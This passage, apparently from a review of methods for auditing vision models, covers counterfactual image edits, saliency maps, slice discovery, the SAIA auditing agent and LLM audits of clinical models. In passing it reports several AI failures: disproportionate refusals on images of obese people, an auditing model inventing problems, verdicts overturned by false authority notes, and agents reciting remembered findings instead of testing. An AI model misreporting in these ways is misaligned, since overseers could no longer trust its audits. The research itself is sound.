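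For the other services, replacing the white background with a scene mostly removed gendered tags. Watson identified 268 people as men or women on the white background but none in five of the eight scenes. A tagger returns a limited number of tags, so tags for shelves and dresses may have displaced tags for the person. Customers would notice this loss of tags, but it is not evidence of a stereotype.

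Barlas and colleagues conclude that Clarifai's tags come closest to human stereotyping. The dress shop and the garage support this, but the sports bar doesn't. The workers rated it fairly masculine, at 7, yet Clarifai identified 250 people as women there, compared with 217 in the nursery. Something else in that photograph may have affected the tags. The study used only one picture per scene, which the researchers list as a limitation, so it shows that these pictures changed the tags, but not that garages or nurseries generally do.

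### Faces altered by a generator

Pasting can change a person's surroundings, but changing the apparent gender or race of a face requires a generative model. Joo and Kärkkäinen used a network with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses a face into a list of numbers and is trained to leave out information about gender. The decoder rebuilds the face from those numbers and a separate value for gender, which the researchers can set. They trained a similar network for race.

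"Gender Slopes" used about 64,500 pictures of people in 129 occupations, collected through Google's image search, to make more than 300,000 altered versions. For gender, each picture had seven versions, with apparent gender set by a number a that ranged from −2 (feminine) to 2 (masculine), with 0 as neutral. The researchers sent the altered versions to the image taggers of Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai. For each label, they divided its frequency at each value of a by its frequency at a = 0 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope measures how strongly the label depends on the edit.

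Clarifai's label "secretary" had a slope of −0.273. Assuming a straight line through the neutral face, the label was about 1.75 times as frequent at a = −1 as at a = 1. Clarifai's "film director" (0.342) and IBM's "scientist" (0.254) leaned masculine. "Nurse" leaned feminine at Google (−0.073), IBM (−0.046) and Amazon (−0.031). The services were generally less sensitive to the race edit, although several of IBM's labels had large slopes. Because each slope is relative to the label's own frequency, a label that the service seldom returns can still have a steep slope.

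Generators often change more than one property. If most of the smiling faces in the training pictures are women, a network set to make a face more feminine may also add a smile, and the smile may be what changes the label. To limit this, Joo and Kärkkäinen also trained the network on attributes such as smiling and youth, and held those fixed while they varied gender or race. They then pasted only the facial skin back into the original picture, so hair, clothes and background stayed the same. In their example pictures, the original network opens a person's mouth as it changes race, and the modified network does not.

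These precautions cover only the attributes that someone thought to label. An edit that makes a face look more feminine could still add make-up or smooth the skin, and it is debatable whether those changes are side effects or part of looking feminine. An auditor can ask people to rate the altered faces for properties that should have stayed the same. It also helps to repeat the audit with a generator that has a different design and was trained on other pictures, because the two generators are less likely to share side effects.

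The labels that Amazon's tagger returned more often for masculine versions were "attorney" (0.113) and "executive" (0.055). Schwemmer and colleagues found that the same service favoured the same two labels for men in real photographs, the official portraits of members of Congress. Differences in clothing or pose could explain the result for the portraits, and flaws in the generator could explain the result for the altered faces, but neither easily explains both.

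Joo and Kärkkäinen also found that their image-search results for many occupations were heavily skewed towards one gender. For example, 86% of the people in the pictures for "nurse" were women. Joo and Kärkkäinen suggest that similar pictures online gave the services their biases. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

### Chat models and generated people

Newer image generators can produce whole scenes with a different person in each version. In *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024) used 171,000 such pictures of people at work. Each set of pictures keeps the occupation and setting the same and varies two attributes, such as race and gender, or gender and a physical characteristic like body type, age or tattoos. They asked five open models the same questions about each picture and collected more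 than 57 million responses. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on a smaller sample because of the cost of its API.

A separate program scored each answer for toxicity from 0 to 1. For each set, the researchers subtracted the lowest score from the highest. When they asked for five keywords about the person and varied gender and physical characteristics, this difference averaged 0.21 for the open model LLaVA-7b and 0.08 for GPT-4o. In the worst tenth of the sets, it exceeded 0.42 for LLaVA-7b and 0.18 for GPT-4o.

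A positive difference between the highest and lowest scores in a set does not prove bias on its own, because any model whose wording varies at random will produce one. The difference also tends to grow with the number of pictures in the set. Which group had the highest score is more informative, since random variation would spread the highest scores evenly across groups. In the sets with the largest differences, pictures of obese people had the highest toxicity in 60% to 80% of cases where body type and gender varied, and pictures of Black men and women had it in 40% to 50% of cases where race and gender varied.

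Toxicity scores are also hard to interpret when the edit changes body type, because an accurate word such as "overweight" may raise them. Some of the study's other results avoid this problem. All the models used fewer words related to competence for pictures of obese and old people than for pictures of other groups. They also tended to rate obese people lower on job performance, though their numerical ratings hardly differed for most other groups.

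GPT-4o refused to answer the keyword question for 4% to 6% of the pictures of obese people, about five times the rate for other groups. Howard and colleagues suggest that a filter may have blocked toxic answers, but they could not check this from outside. If they are right, the filter accounts for part of GPT-4o's lower toxicity, but it also makes the service less useful for pictures of obese people than for pictures of other groups.

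To check whether the generated pictures caused the results, the researchers repeated the test on 4,934 real photographs. The photographs did not form matched sets, so this was an ordinary comparison of groups. The model BakLLaVA again had the highest toxicity, and all five open models produced their most toxic text for pictures of Black people. The race result is therefore unlikely to come only from the image generator, though this test doesn't confirm the size of the effect.

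More recent studies apply the method to other properties. *Cultural Counterfactuals* (2026) tests vision-language models for cultural bias with counterfactual examples. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) makes edits with a known right answer, such as adding a stripe to a familiar logo, and asks the model to count the edited feature. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered every question about the unedited pictures correctly. On the edited pictures, they gave the answer for the familiar version 75.7% of the time. The most accurate model, o4-mini, was right 20.25% of the time.

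The questions about unedited pictures are an important control because they check whether the models knew the logo or the animal in the first place. The models usually gave the number of stripes in the ordinary logo, whereas a model that couldn't make out the stripes would give various wrong numbers. Companies have since released newer models, so these percentages may no longer describe current services.

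### Noise, blur and bad weather

A short formula can add blur, noise or fog to any picture, so these edits need no generator. In *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022) applied 15 such corruptions at five levels of severity to 66,662 photographs, which made 5,066,312 images including the originals. They sent all of the images to the face detectors of Amazon, Microsoft and Google and to three academic detectors. The experiment cost $17,507.55, or a little over a tenth of a cent per query to a commercial service.

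A face detector draws a rectangle around each face. None of the four photograph collections came with correct rectangles, so the researchers compared each detector's rectangles on the corrupted pictures with its own rectangles on the clean ones. This isolates the effect of the corruption and avoids the need to label the photographs. But it doesn't measure accuracy on clean pictures, so a detector that misplaces a face in the same way every time gets a perfect score.

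All six detectors were less stable for older people than for middle-aged people. In the one collection with labels for skin type, all six were also less stable for darker-skinned people. Men fared worse than women in 19 of the 24 combinations of detector and collection, which is the opposite of what the audits of gender classification found. The commercial detectors had no systematic advantage over the academic ones, whose developers had not tried to reduce such gaps.

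Only part of this result is causal. When a detector stops finding a face after Dooley and colleagues blur the picture, the blur caused the failure. But they did not change anyone's age, gender or skin type, so the comparison between groups is still between different people in different photographs. They suggest that hair may affect how much of the picture a woman's head takes up, which could explain the gender result, but they had no data to test this. The gap between skin types disappeared in dim light, so lighting clearly affects its size. The researchers state that they do not examine cause and effect.

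### Skin lesions redrawn by a generator

In all the experiments described so far, the researchers decided in advance which property to change. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues instead used a generator to find out which properties matter, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (published in a journal in 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*). They tested five classifiers that predict whether a skin lesion is malignant, including two from smartphone apps, using melanomas and harmless lesions that resemble them.

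For each photograph, the generator made two versions close to the original, one that the classifier scored as benign and one that it scored as malignant. The researchers compared these versions with each other rather than with the original. Any flaw that the generator adds to every picture appears in both, so it can't be mistaken for a reason behind the classifier's answer. The researchers also modified the training so that the generator changed only attributes that moved the classifier's output in the intended direction.

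After discarding pairs with visible artefacts, two dermatologists independently examined thousands of pairs without knowing which version was which. They recorded every difference they could see and name. Darker pigment in the lesion was the most frequent difference for all five classifiers, and dermatologists use it as a warning sign too. But the pairs also differed in the skin around the lesion, including its hair, brown spots and pinkness. The same feature sometimes shifted different classifiers' predictions in opposite directions.

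The researchers then tested the effect of pinkness without a generator, by shifting the colours of 20,260 real photographs and recording how each classifier's output changed. Making the pictures pinker lowered the output of a classifier called DeepDerm by up to 0.17, towards benign, and moved the output of the Scanoma app's classifier towards malignant. Both results agreed with the dermatologists' records. The shift resembles a change in a camera's colour balance, so the altered pictures are close to ones a patient might take.

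An outsider could repeat the colour test through any API that returns scores, but could not repeat the search that led to it. The generator trains together with the classifier, so the researchers needed the models themselves, and the developers of some other well-known classifiers declined to share their weights. Also, only a few properties can be changed with an edit as simple as the colour shift. DeGrave and colleagues note that no available technique could reliably add an irregular pigment pattern to a lesion without changing something else.

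The malignant versions often had darker skin around the lesion, which could mean that the classifiers respond to skin tone, to lighting or to both. Even access to the models themselves did not settle which, and the generator may not separate the two. The answer affects how to fix the classifiers, but patients with dark skin could be worse off either way, because cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately.

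### Maps made by hiding parts of an image

An auditor who does not know which part of an image matters can narrow the search by hiding parts of it. RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in 2018, covers random parts of an image many times and records the model's score each time. Each mask starts as a coarse grid, 7 × 7 in the original experiments, whose cells are randomly visible or hidden. RISE then enlarges the grid to the size of the image, smooths it and shifts it by a random amount.

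A pixel's importance is the average score over the masks that leave it visible. If f is the score for a label, I the image, and Mᵢ(p) is 1 where mask i leaves pixel p visible and 0 where it hides it, then with N masks the estimate is

importance of p ≈ Σᵢ f(I masked by Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(p) / (N · q),

where q is the chance that a mask leaves a pixel visible, usually one half. Suppose the waterbird score averages 0.60 over all masks. If it averages 0.75 when the gull's beak is visible, the beak raises the score. A patch of sky with an average of 0.60 makes no difference.

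RISE needs many queries because each mask also hides other parts of the image, which affect the score too. If scores vary between masks with a standard deviation of 0.3, then with 100 masks the difference in average score between masks that show the beak and masks that hide it has a standard error of about 0.06. With 4,000 masks it is about 0.01. The original experiments used 4,000 masks per image for one network and 8,000 for another. At the average price that Dooley and colleagues paid, 8,000 queries would cost about nine dollars, so an auditor can afford maps of a few dozen images but perhaps not of a whole audit set.

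LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, divides the image into patches of similar colour and texture. It hides random combinations of patches, records the model's scores and fits a linear model that predicts the score from which patches are visible. The fit gives more weight to combinations with fewer hidden patches. Each patch's coefficient is its estimated importance. The standard software uses 1,000 queries per image by default, fewer than RISE, because it estimates the importance of only dozens of patches. However, the resulting map depends on where the patch boundaries fall, and it can't separate the effects of two things within one patch.

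Both methods work from scores alone, without weights or gradients. If the API omits labels below a threshold, the auditor has to count the missing scores as zero, which makes the map cruder.

A map can also fail to show how parts of the image combine. Suppose a classifier gives a gull a waterbird score of 0.9 if either its beak or its feet are visible, and 0.1 otherwise. If each part is independently visible half the time, the score averages 0.7 overall and 0.9 when the beak is visible. A second classifier gives 0.9 only if both parts are visible, so its score averages 0.3 overall and 0.5 when the beak is visible. For both classifiers, the average score when the beak is visible is 0.2 above the overall average, and the same is true for the feet, so the two maps look the same after the usual rescaling of colours. But covering only the beak would reverse the second classifier's answer without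 changing the first's.

Masked pictures also look unlike anything in ordinary use. A gull behind a grey patch may lose its waterbird score because the beak is gone, or because the edge of the patch looks like something else. The auditor can repeat the map with blurred patches and see whether the same regions stand out. A realistic edit, such as replacing the forest with an open field, is also a useful check on an important region.

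Even an accurate map shows only where the important pixels are, not which of their properties matters. If the map highlights the forest behind the gull, the classifier may be responding to the green colour, the vertical lines of the bamboo or the low light. A property such as a pink tint can cover the whole photograph, so hiding any one part removes little of it and the map may show nothing unusual. DeGrave and colleagues argue that such maps would probably have missed most of the attributes their dermatologists found, because those attributes overlap within the lesion or spread across the picture.

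A map is therefore most useful for choosing what to edit next. If it highlights the forest, the auditor can remove the green in one version and blur the bamboo's lines in another, then count the labels that change in each. Some software agents now choose and make such edits. A map also explains the answer for only one image, so auditors need a different kind of search to find a concept that raises the score for a whole class.

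## Automated searches tested on models with planted shortcuts

Almost all the audits described so far began with a guess about what might matter, such as a person's skin type or a garage in the background. Such an audit misses any property that nobody thought to label or edit. In *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, Li and Xu (2021) point out that auditors of face classifiers tend to test legally protected attributes such as age and gender. They may overlook hair length or the presence of children, which can correlate with gender in photographs.

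Li and Xu's method searches an image generator for a direction of change that strongly changes the classifier's output, and a person then looks at the resulting images to name the property. The search uses gradients through the classifier, which an inference API doesn't provide. Other methods need only the model's outputs. Researchers test these methods on models with planted shortcuts, which are dependences they build into a model so they can check the search's results against a known answer.

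### Grouping a classifier's failures

A slice is a subset of images that share a describable property and on which a model does unusually badly, such as waterbirds over land. Slice discovery looks for such subsets without a list of suspected properties. The auditor sends a large set of labelled images to the service and records which answers are wrong. Software then turns each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images have similar lists, and looks for clusters with a high error rate. Finally, a person or a language model names what the images in each cluster share, such as bamboo behind the bird.

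The auditor needs the correct answer for every photograph, but doesn't need labels for backgrounds or other properties. The photographs must also include cases where the shortcut fails. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that test images often contain the same misleading correlations as the training images. If an auditor collected 1,000 photographs with the same mix as the Waterbirds training set, only about 12 would show a waterbird over land. A classifier with 60% accuracy on that group would get about five of them wrong, which leaves very few errors to form a cluster.

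Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, tested four slice discovery methods on planted slices. They first trained networks to detect squares in simple drawings of squares, circles, rectangles and text. To plant a slice, they mislabeled every training image with a certain combination of features. The 100 resulting models had one to three planted slices each and classified almost all other images correctly.

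Each method could return up to ten groups of images. The researchers counted a slice as found if the groups with at least 80% of their images in the slice together contained at least 80% of the slice's images. They then repeated the experiment on photographs from COCO, a public collection, with planted slices such as "elephants with people", and lowered both thresholds to 50%.

| Method | Source of the numbers that describe each image | Slices found, drawings | Slices found, photographs | False groups, drawings |
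|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | The audited model's hidden layers | 88% | 48% | 2% |
| Spotlight | The audited model's hidden layers | 79% | 14% | 9% |
| Domino | CLIP, a public model | 64% | 38% | 7% |
| Barlow | A separately trained model | 43% | 9% | 3% |

All four methods found far fewer slices in photographs, even though the thresholds were easier to meet. They also did worse when a model had several slices, often because they merged two slices into one group.

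An outsider cannot run PlaneSpot or Spotlight through an inference API, because both need values from hidden layers, which the API does not return. Domino does not need them, and on photographs it did much better than Spotlight. It found fewer slices than PlaneSpot, but both figures have a standard error of about five percentage points, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

The error rate inside a returned group is also misleading, because the methods look for errors. Suppose a classifier is right about 90% of photographs of zebras with people. As Plumb and colleagues point out, a method could return only the 10% it gets wrong. The auditor might then conclude that the classifier always fails on zebras with people. To measure the true rate, the auditor has to test new photographs that fit the group's description.

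Newer methods often tag each image and then group images by tag. According to *FailureAtlas* (2025), these methods still depend on a fixed set of images, which may cover some situations poorly and may not let the auditor isolate the cause of a failure. An auditor with an image generator can create the missing cases.

### One round with a self-reflective agent

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) introduced SAIA, a software agent that plans and runs such experiments. SAIA builds on MAIA (Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent), a 2024 system by some of the same researchers, which also proposes and tests hypotheses but does not check its final conclusion. In SAIA, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes short programs that call tools to generate images from text, edit images, summarise what a set of images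 has in common and send images to the audited model.

In one run, the researchers gave SAIA a model that detects teddy bears. A round goes as follows:

1. SAIA retrieves the photographs from ImageNet that get the highest teddy bear scores, and lists properties that might explain them.
2. It generates or edits images to test each property. For example, it might place the same bear in a classroom and in a bedroom, and compare the two scores.
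3. It states a conclusion. In this run, the conclusion was that the model favours teddy bears in educational settings.
4. A separate copy of the language model reads the conclusion and writes 20 descriptions of teddy bear pictures, 10 that should score high and 10 that should score low. A generator turns them into images, and the audited model scores them.
5. If the average scores of the two sets are too close, SAIA looks for the reason and starts another round. Here the highest scores came from pictures in which a child interacted directly with the bear, so SAIA narrowed its hypothesis to that.

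The researchers allow up to ten rounds, but most runs stop after two to four. Ten rounds cost about $3, mainly for the language models, and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes.

Like UNBOX, another search method, SAIA needs scores but no weights or gradients. Its first step could still be expensive with a commercial service, because it scores all of ImageNet to find the highest-scoring photographs. At a tenth of a cent per query, a million photographs would cost about $1,000, though an auditor could use a smaller collection or reuse the same answers for other labels. With label-only access, SAIA would miss any effect too small to change the label.

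### 130 models with a known dependence

To test SAIA, Li and colleagues built 130 models with 18 kinds of planted dependence, including the colour or material of an object, its surroundings, and the age or gender of a person next to it. They made each model by combining an existing object detector with a second model that checks for the attribute, rather than by training a network to learn the dependence. For example, a model that detects birds but depends on a beach returns the bird detector's score if the second model finds a beach in the picture, and a lower score otherwise.

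A parameter α between 0 and 1 sets the strength of the dependence. The paper calls α a factor that multiplies the score, which would make 0.9 a mild reduction. But it treats 0.9 as a stronger dependence than 0.5, and in its measurements accuracy falls as α rises. These results make sense if α is the share of the score that the model removes, so that

score without the attribute = (1 − α) × detector's score.

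A bird that scores 0.8 on a beach would then score 0.08 elsewhere if α is 0.9, and 0.40 if α is 0.5. One line in the paper's appendix describes α = 1 as "no discount", which conflicts with this reading, but it also conflicts with the rest of the paper.

Li and colleagues compared SAIA with three alternatives that don't revise their conclusions: a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and language model, the best of ten independent runs of that agent, and a method that only describes the highest-scoring images. To test each conclusion, the researchers generated ten images that should score high if it was correct and ten that should score low, then counted how many scored as predicted. On this measure, SAIA improved over successive rounds and ended well above all three alternatives. However, SAIA's self-test uses nearly the same procedure, so the measure favours an agent that keeps revising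 until it passes.

A second comparison, which depends less on the self-test, used GPT-4 to judge which of two conclusions was closer to the true description of the planted dependence. For the stronger dependence, GPT-4 chose SAIA's conclusion over a competitor's 59% to 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Revision therefore seems to help, but less than the first measure suggests.

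The researchers also built ten models that depend on two attributes. Five give a high score only if both are present, for example when a bench is wooden and on a beach. The other five give a high score if either is present.

| Attributes the model needs | Agent | Found both | Found one | Found neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both together | SAIA | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Both together | MAIA | 0% | 80% | 20% |
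| Either one | SAIA | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Either one | MAIA | 0% | 40% | 60% |

If either attribute is enough, changing one at a time can show no effect. A wooden bench on a beach keeps its score when the beach is replaced with a forest, or when the bench is repainted to look like metal. The score drops only when both attributes are removed. Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA probably stops once it has found one attribute, but that explains only one of the five cases, since in three it found neither. In one run it concluded that the model preferred "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings", which are often wooden. Each group had only five models, so the difference between 80% and 20% is three models.

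### Findings in CLIP and YOLOv8

Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on CLIP and on YOLOv8, an object detector they tested on road scenes. Neither model had planted shortcuts. According to SAIA, CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists, while YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and detects cyclists better from behind or at a 45-degree angle.

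The researchers then selected real photographs with and without each attribute. The table gives the average score for photographs with the attribute, then for those without it.

| Model and label | Attribute | Generated images | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, cyclist | Rear or 45-degree view | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
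| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

All the differences go in the predicted direction on real photographs, so the image generator alone does not explain them. But the real photographs were not counterfactual pairs. Pedestrians on a crosswalk may be closer to the camera or less hidden by parked cars, and either could raise the score. An auditor could test this by editing the crosswalk out of the photographs.

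There is no independent record of which attributes these two models rely on, so the scores can show that an attribute predicts the output, but not whether SAIA described it correctly or missed a more important one. It is also debatable whether the classroom is a shortcut, because without it even a person might not recognise someone in a photograph as a teacher. Li and colleagues leave it to users to judge whether a dependence is harmful.

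### Searching without right answers

Some uses of vision models have no errors to count. An image search for "person" over a collection of portraits has no correct order of results, so slice discovery cannot start from failures. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this case. It applies to vision-language models that score how well an image matches a text, and it requires a collection of images (which can be unlabelled), the audited model's score for each image, and a separate model that writes captions.

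A language model first extracts words and phrases such as "smiling" or "black shirt" from the captions, and software merges those with the same meaning. SPELUNKA then ranks the images by their score for the auditor's query and calculates, for each property e,

Δ(e) = share of top-ranked images with e − share of all images with e.

If 70% of the top-ranked faces are smiling, compared with 40% of the whole collection, Δ is 30 percentage points. The method uses the scores only to rank images, so in principle it would also work with a service that searches the auditor's own collection and returns only the best matches.

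The captioner makes mistakes, but Parent and colleagues show that under certain conditions these don't reverse the result. Suppose it mentions a smile for a share t of smiling faces and a share u of other faces. The measured difference is then, on average, (t − u) times the true one. For example, let t = 0.6 and u = 0.1, and suppose 70% of the top-ranked faces and 40% of all faces are smiling. The captions would mention smiles for 45% and 30%, so the measured difference is 15 points instead of 30, but in the same direction. This assumes that the captioner's error rates are the same for top-ranked images as for the rest. If the audited model ranks large, clear faces higher, the captioner may detect more of the smiles among them, and part of the measured difference would come from the captions.

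On FairFace, the researchers searched for "person" with several models. For AIMv2, an image encoder from Apple, the share of Asian women was 18.7 percentage points higher among the top-ranked images than in the whole collection, and the share of Asian men was 16.9 points higher. When the researchers repeated the search on UTKFace, another collection of faces, 14 of 15 associations had the same direction, though some were much weaker. For one version of CLIP, the excess of shirts fell from 6.1 points to 0.4.

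The tests of SPELUNKA with known answers are less demanding than those of SAIA. In one, the researchers turned half of a set of television photographs grey and searched for "expensive" with CLIP. None of the top 20 results was grey, and SPELUNKA identified "black-and-white" as the most affected property. The researchers altered the images and not the model, so the test shows that SPELUNKA can detect a strong preference CLIP already had. In the other, SPELUNKA extracted words such as "ocean" and "forest" from captions of Waterbirds images. This shows that the captions mention backgrounds, but not that the audited model relies on those backgrounds.

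SPELUNKA finds only associations, so an auditor who learns that smiling faces rank higher for "good" still has to edit the smiles to test whether they cause the higher ranking.

### A blinded audit of clinical models

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) ran a test that included models both with and without planted flaws. The models predict the outcome of a stroke from a table of 25 inputs, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient was drowsy. They trained eight models on clinical trial data, four to predict death within six months and four to predict death or dependency, and then made three flawed copies of each.

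The three kinds of flaw all changed the model's log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a predicted risk p. The first lowered the log-odds by 1 for a subgroup of patients, which reduces a risk of 50% to 27%. The second reversed the effect of a known risk factor. The third added or subtracted 1 when age, blood pressure or time since the stroke was above an arbitrary value.

GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, audited each of the 32 models three times without knowing which had flaws. It could run calculations and request predictions, but it had no access to weights or patient records. Liu and Yang set the rules for grading its reports before the first audit, and a program applied them.

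GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on the same model, which had the smallest reversed effect. A script that the researchers wrote found all 24 flaws, but it had an advantage because they knew the three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of established risk factors. The instructions to GPT-6 Astra also named the three kinds, so the experiment does not show how well it would find a kind of flaw it had not been told about.

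The result is weak evidence of how easily an agent could search a vision model. A program can test all 300 pairs of the 25 clinical inputs, but a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, which form about 11 billion pairs. The clinical inputs also have names, so an auditor can switch "drowsy" from 0 to 1 without changing anything else. No single value in a photograph means "forest", and adding a forest changes thousands of values at once.

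Liu and Yang also compared audits that had access to the weights with audits based on queries alone. In each audit, GPT-6 Astra wrote a formula to imitate the model's predictions. For the two neural networks without planted flaws, the formulas reproduced an average of 95.1% of the variation in the output with access to the weights and 94.7% with queries alone. The weights therefore added little to the descriptions of these small networks, but the result could differ for a network with millions of weights and far more inputs. They didn't test whether weights help to find flaws.

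### False alarms

The 96 clinical audits produced 1,132 reports of problems, and the program could check 1,089 of them against the model. Of these, 60% failed the check. It required an average effect of at least 0.25 in the log-odds, which is enough to raise a risk of 50% to about 56%. After seeing the results, Liu and Yang sorted the 655 failed reports by cause:

- 412 described an effect that was present but smaller than 0.25.
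- 79 described an effect that was present for at least 5% of patients but not on average.
- 164, or 15% of all checkable reports, described something that they could not find in the model.

GPT-6 Astra reported more problems for models without a planted flaw (17.3 per run on average) than for models with one (10.0). It listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on models without a planted flaw, although the instructions allowed an empty list.

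Such a rate matters a great deal when serious flaws are rare. Suppose 10 models in 100 have one, and an auditor counts any reported problem as a warning. At the rates in this study, the audit would flag nearly all of the 10 flawed models and about 79 of the 90 others, so only about one warning in nine would be right. The order in which problems are listed helps, because the planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 runs that found it. The first-listed problem passed the program's check in only 6 of the 24 runs on unflawed models. If the auditor counted only first-listed problems that passed the check, about three warnings in ten would be right. Some of the other warnings would still point to real irregularities that a model had learned from its data.

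For vision models, hardly anyone has measured false alarms. Li and colleagues planted a dependence in every test model, so their experiment cannot show how often SAIA would report one in a model without any. SAIA is instructed "to reveal biases in the classifier's behavior", which presupposes that there are some. Plumb and colleagues measured false groups on drawings but could not do so on photographs, because what looks like a false alarm in a model trained on real images could be a weakness that nobody has listed.

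An agent may try dozens of hypotheses, and some will pass an ordinary significance test by chance. An auditor can limit these false alarms by writing down each reported dependence, then testing it once on newly collected or generated images that played no part in the search.

### Limits of what an agent proposes

An agent tests only the hypotheses that its language model comes up with. SAIA's conclusions were less accurate for some models that Li and colleagues built with unusual dependences, such as a tie detector that responds more strongly to ties on women. Li and colleagues think the language model's biases are the likely reason. The image generator adds to the problem, since it almost always draws a man when asked for a person wearing a tie.

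An early conclusion can also influence how an agent reads later evidence. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested language models that use tools to check the work of other agents. A single false note, attributed to an authority, overturned up to 40% of the models' correct verdicts, even though the models had collected decisive evidence. SAIA faces a similar risk, because after the self-test it receives its own earlier conclusion as the hypothesis of "a fellow scientist". The self-test's numerical threshold gives some protection by rejecting conclusions that fail to separate high scores from low ones, but it cannot reveal a dependence that no hypothesis mentions.

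An auditor can rely less on a language model's first guesses by training it for the search. *Differences That Matter* (2025) describes AuditDM, which uses reinforcement learning to train an auditing model to write questions and image edits that make a target model fail. The paper applies AuditDM to chat models that accept pictures. An auditor can also run slice discovery first and give the agent the resulting groups, which come from the target model's actual errors.

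### Planted and natural shortcuts

All these success rates come from flaws that researchers chose, and Plumb and colleagues leave open whether planted slices differ from ones that arise on their own. In their main experiment with photographs, they excluded 25 of the 90 models because they had not learned all the intended slices. The slices in the remaining models may therefore be unusually easy to learn.

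SAIA's test models also differ from ordinary networks in that each has a dependence that a short phrase describes exactly, because the researchers used such a phrase to build it. An ordinary network may respond to a mixture of colour, texture and lighting that has no common name. It may also have many weak dependences instead of one strong one, and SAIA's conclusions were less accurate for weaker dependences.

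Some natural shortcuts are easy to describe but hard to guess. The reproducibility study cites a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture. An agent that only generated new pictures of horses would be unlikely to add such a tag. An agent that could also see the highest-scoring photographs from a collection might find the shortcut, but only if the collection contained photographs with the tag and they were among the highest-scoring.

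Well-known natural examples have a different weakness as tests. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that an agent may reproduce published findings from memory. For example, a language model that has read about Waterbirds could name the background as the shortcut without running any experiments.

*GH-ESD* (2025) instead builds its answer key from real failures of several object detectors, which experts grouped and marked in the images. This avoids artificial flaws, but the key includes only failures the experts noticed. If a search finds a real weakness they missed, the test counts it as a false alarm.

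## Recovering what a class means to a classifier from its scores

SAIA starts from photographs that already score highly for a class and looks for what they share. An auditor can also start without any photographs, by generating an image and changing it until the classifier gives it a high score for the class. If the highest-scoring image for "waterbird" is mostly lake, the classifier may be using the background as a shortcut.

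### Activation maximisation

Researchers call this approach activation maximisation. For a classifier φ and a class j, the aim is to find the input x with the highest output for that class:

x* = argmaxₓ φ(x)ⱼ.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues described the idea in 2009 for neurons inside a network, and it works the same way for the outputs. The usual procedure starts from a random image, uses the gradient to change each pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the output, and repeats.

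An auditor without access to gradients could estimate one by changing the picture's values one at a time and reading the new score after each change. At a tenth of a cent per query, one step would cost about $150 for a picture with about 150,000 values, and the procedure needs many steps. Changing many values at once takes fewer queries but gives a noisier estimate.

The resulting pictures can also be hard to interpret. According to *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025), early methods often produced unrealistic images, and later ones improved on this by searching only among pictures that an image generator can make. The paper's method, also called DEXTER, searches among words. A language model fills the gap in a sentence such as "a picture of a ___", the image generator Stable Diffusion makes a picture from the sentence, and the classifier scores the picture. The software then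 follows the gradient back from the score, through the classifier and the generator, to a list of 768 numbers that steers the language model's choice of word. In one run for the class "patio", the word changed from "head" and "book" to "tree", "house", "courtyard" and "terrace", and finally "patio".

For a Waterbirds classifier, DEXTER returned "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for landbirds, and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for waterbirds. None of the eight words names a bird. But DEXTER needs gradients, so an outsider cannot run it through an API.

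### UNBOX

UNBOX, which Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026) introduced in *UNBOX* in March 2026, also searches among words, but replaces the gradient with written advice. It starts from the prompt "a picture of a random object". At each step t, an image generator called FLUX.1-schnell turns the current prompt into a picture, and the classifier returns a score sₜ for the class. UNBOX then calculates two numbers. The trend compares the score with a moving average m of the earlier scores:

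Tₜ = sₜ − mₜ₋₁, where mₜ₋₁ = α sₜ₋₁ + (1 − α) mₜ₋₂.

The constant α sets how much the most recent score counts. UNBOX treats a trend above 0.0001 as "up", one below −0.0001 as "down" and anything between as "flat". The intensity measures how far the score falls short of a target τ:

Iₜ = max(0, τ − sₜ).

The intensity determines whether the next change to the prompt should be strong, moderate or very small. In the main experiments, the target score τ is 0.01, which is low but still ten times the average score of 0.001 across ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

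A lookup table turns the trend and the intensity into a short piece of advice, for example that confidence has improved but is still very low, so the subject and context need strong changes. A language model, called the feedback agent, reads the prompt and the advice and suggests edits. A second agent applies them and writes a new prompt of at most 20 words. Both agents run on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

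The table follows a search for the ImageNet class "dog sled", with invented prompts and scores and α set to 0.5.

| Step | Prompt | Score | Average before | Trend | Intensity | Advice |
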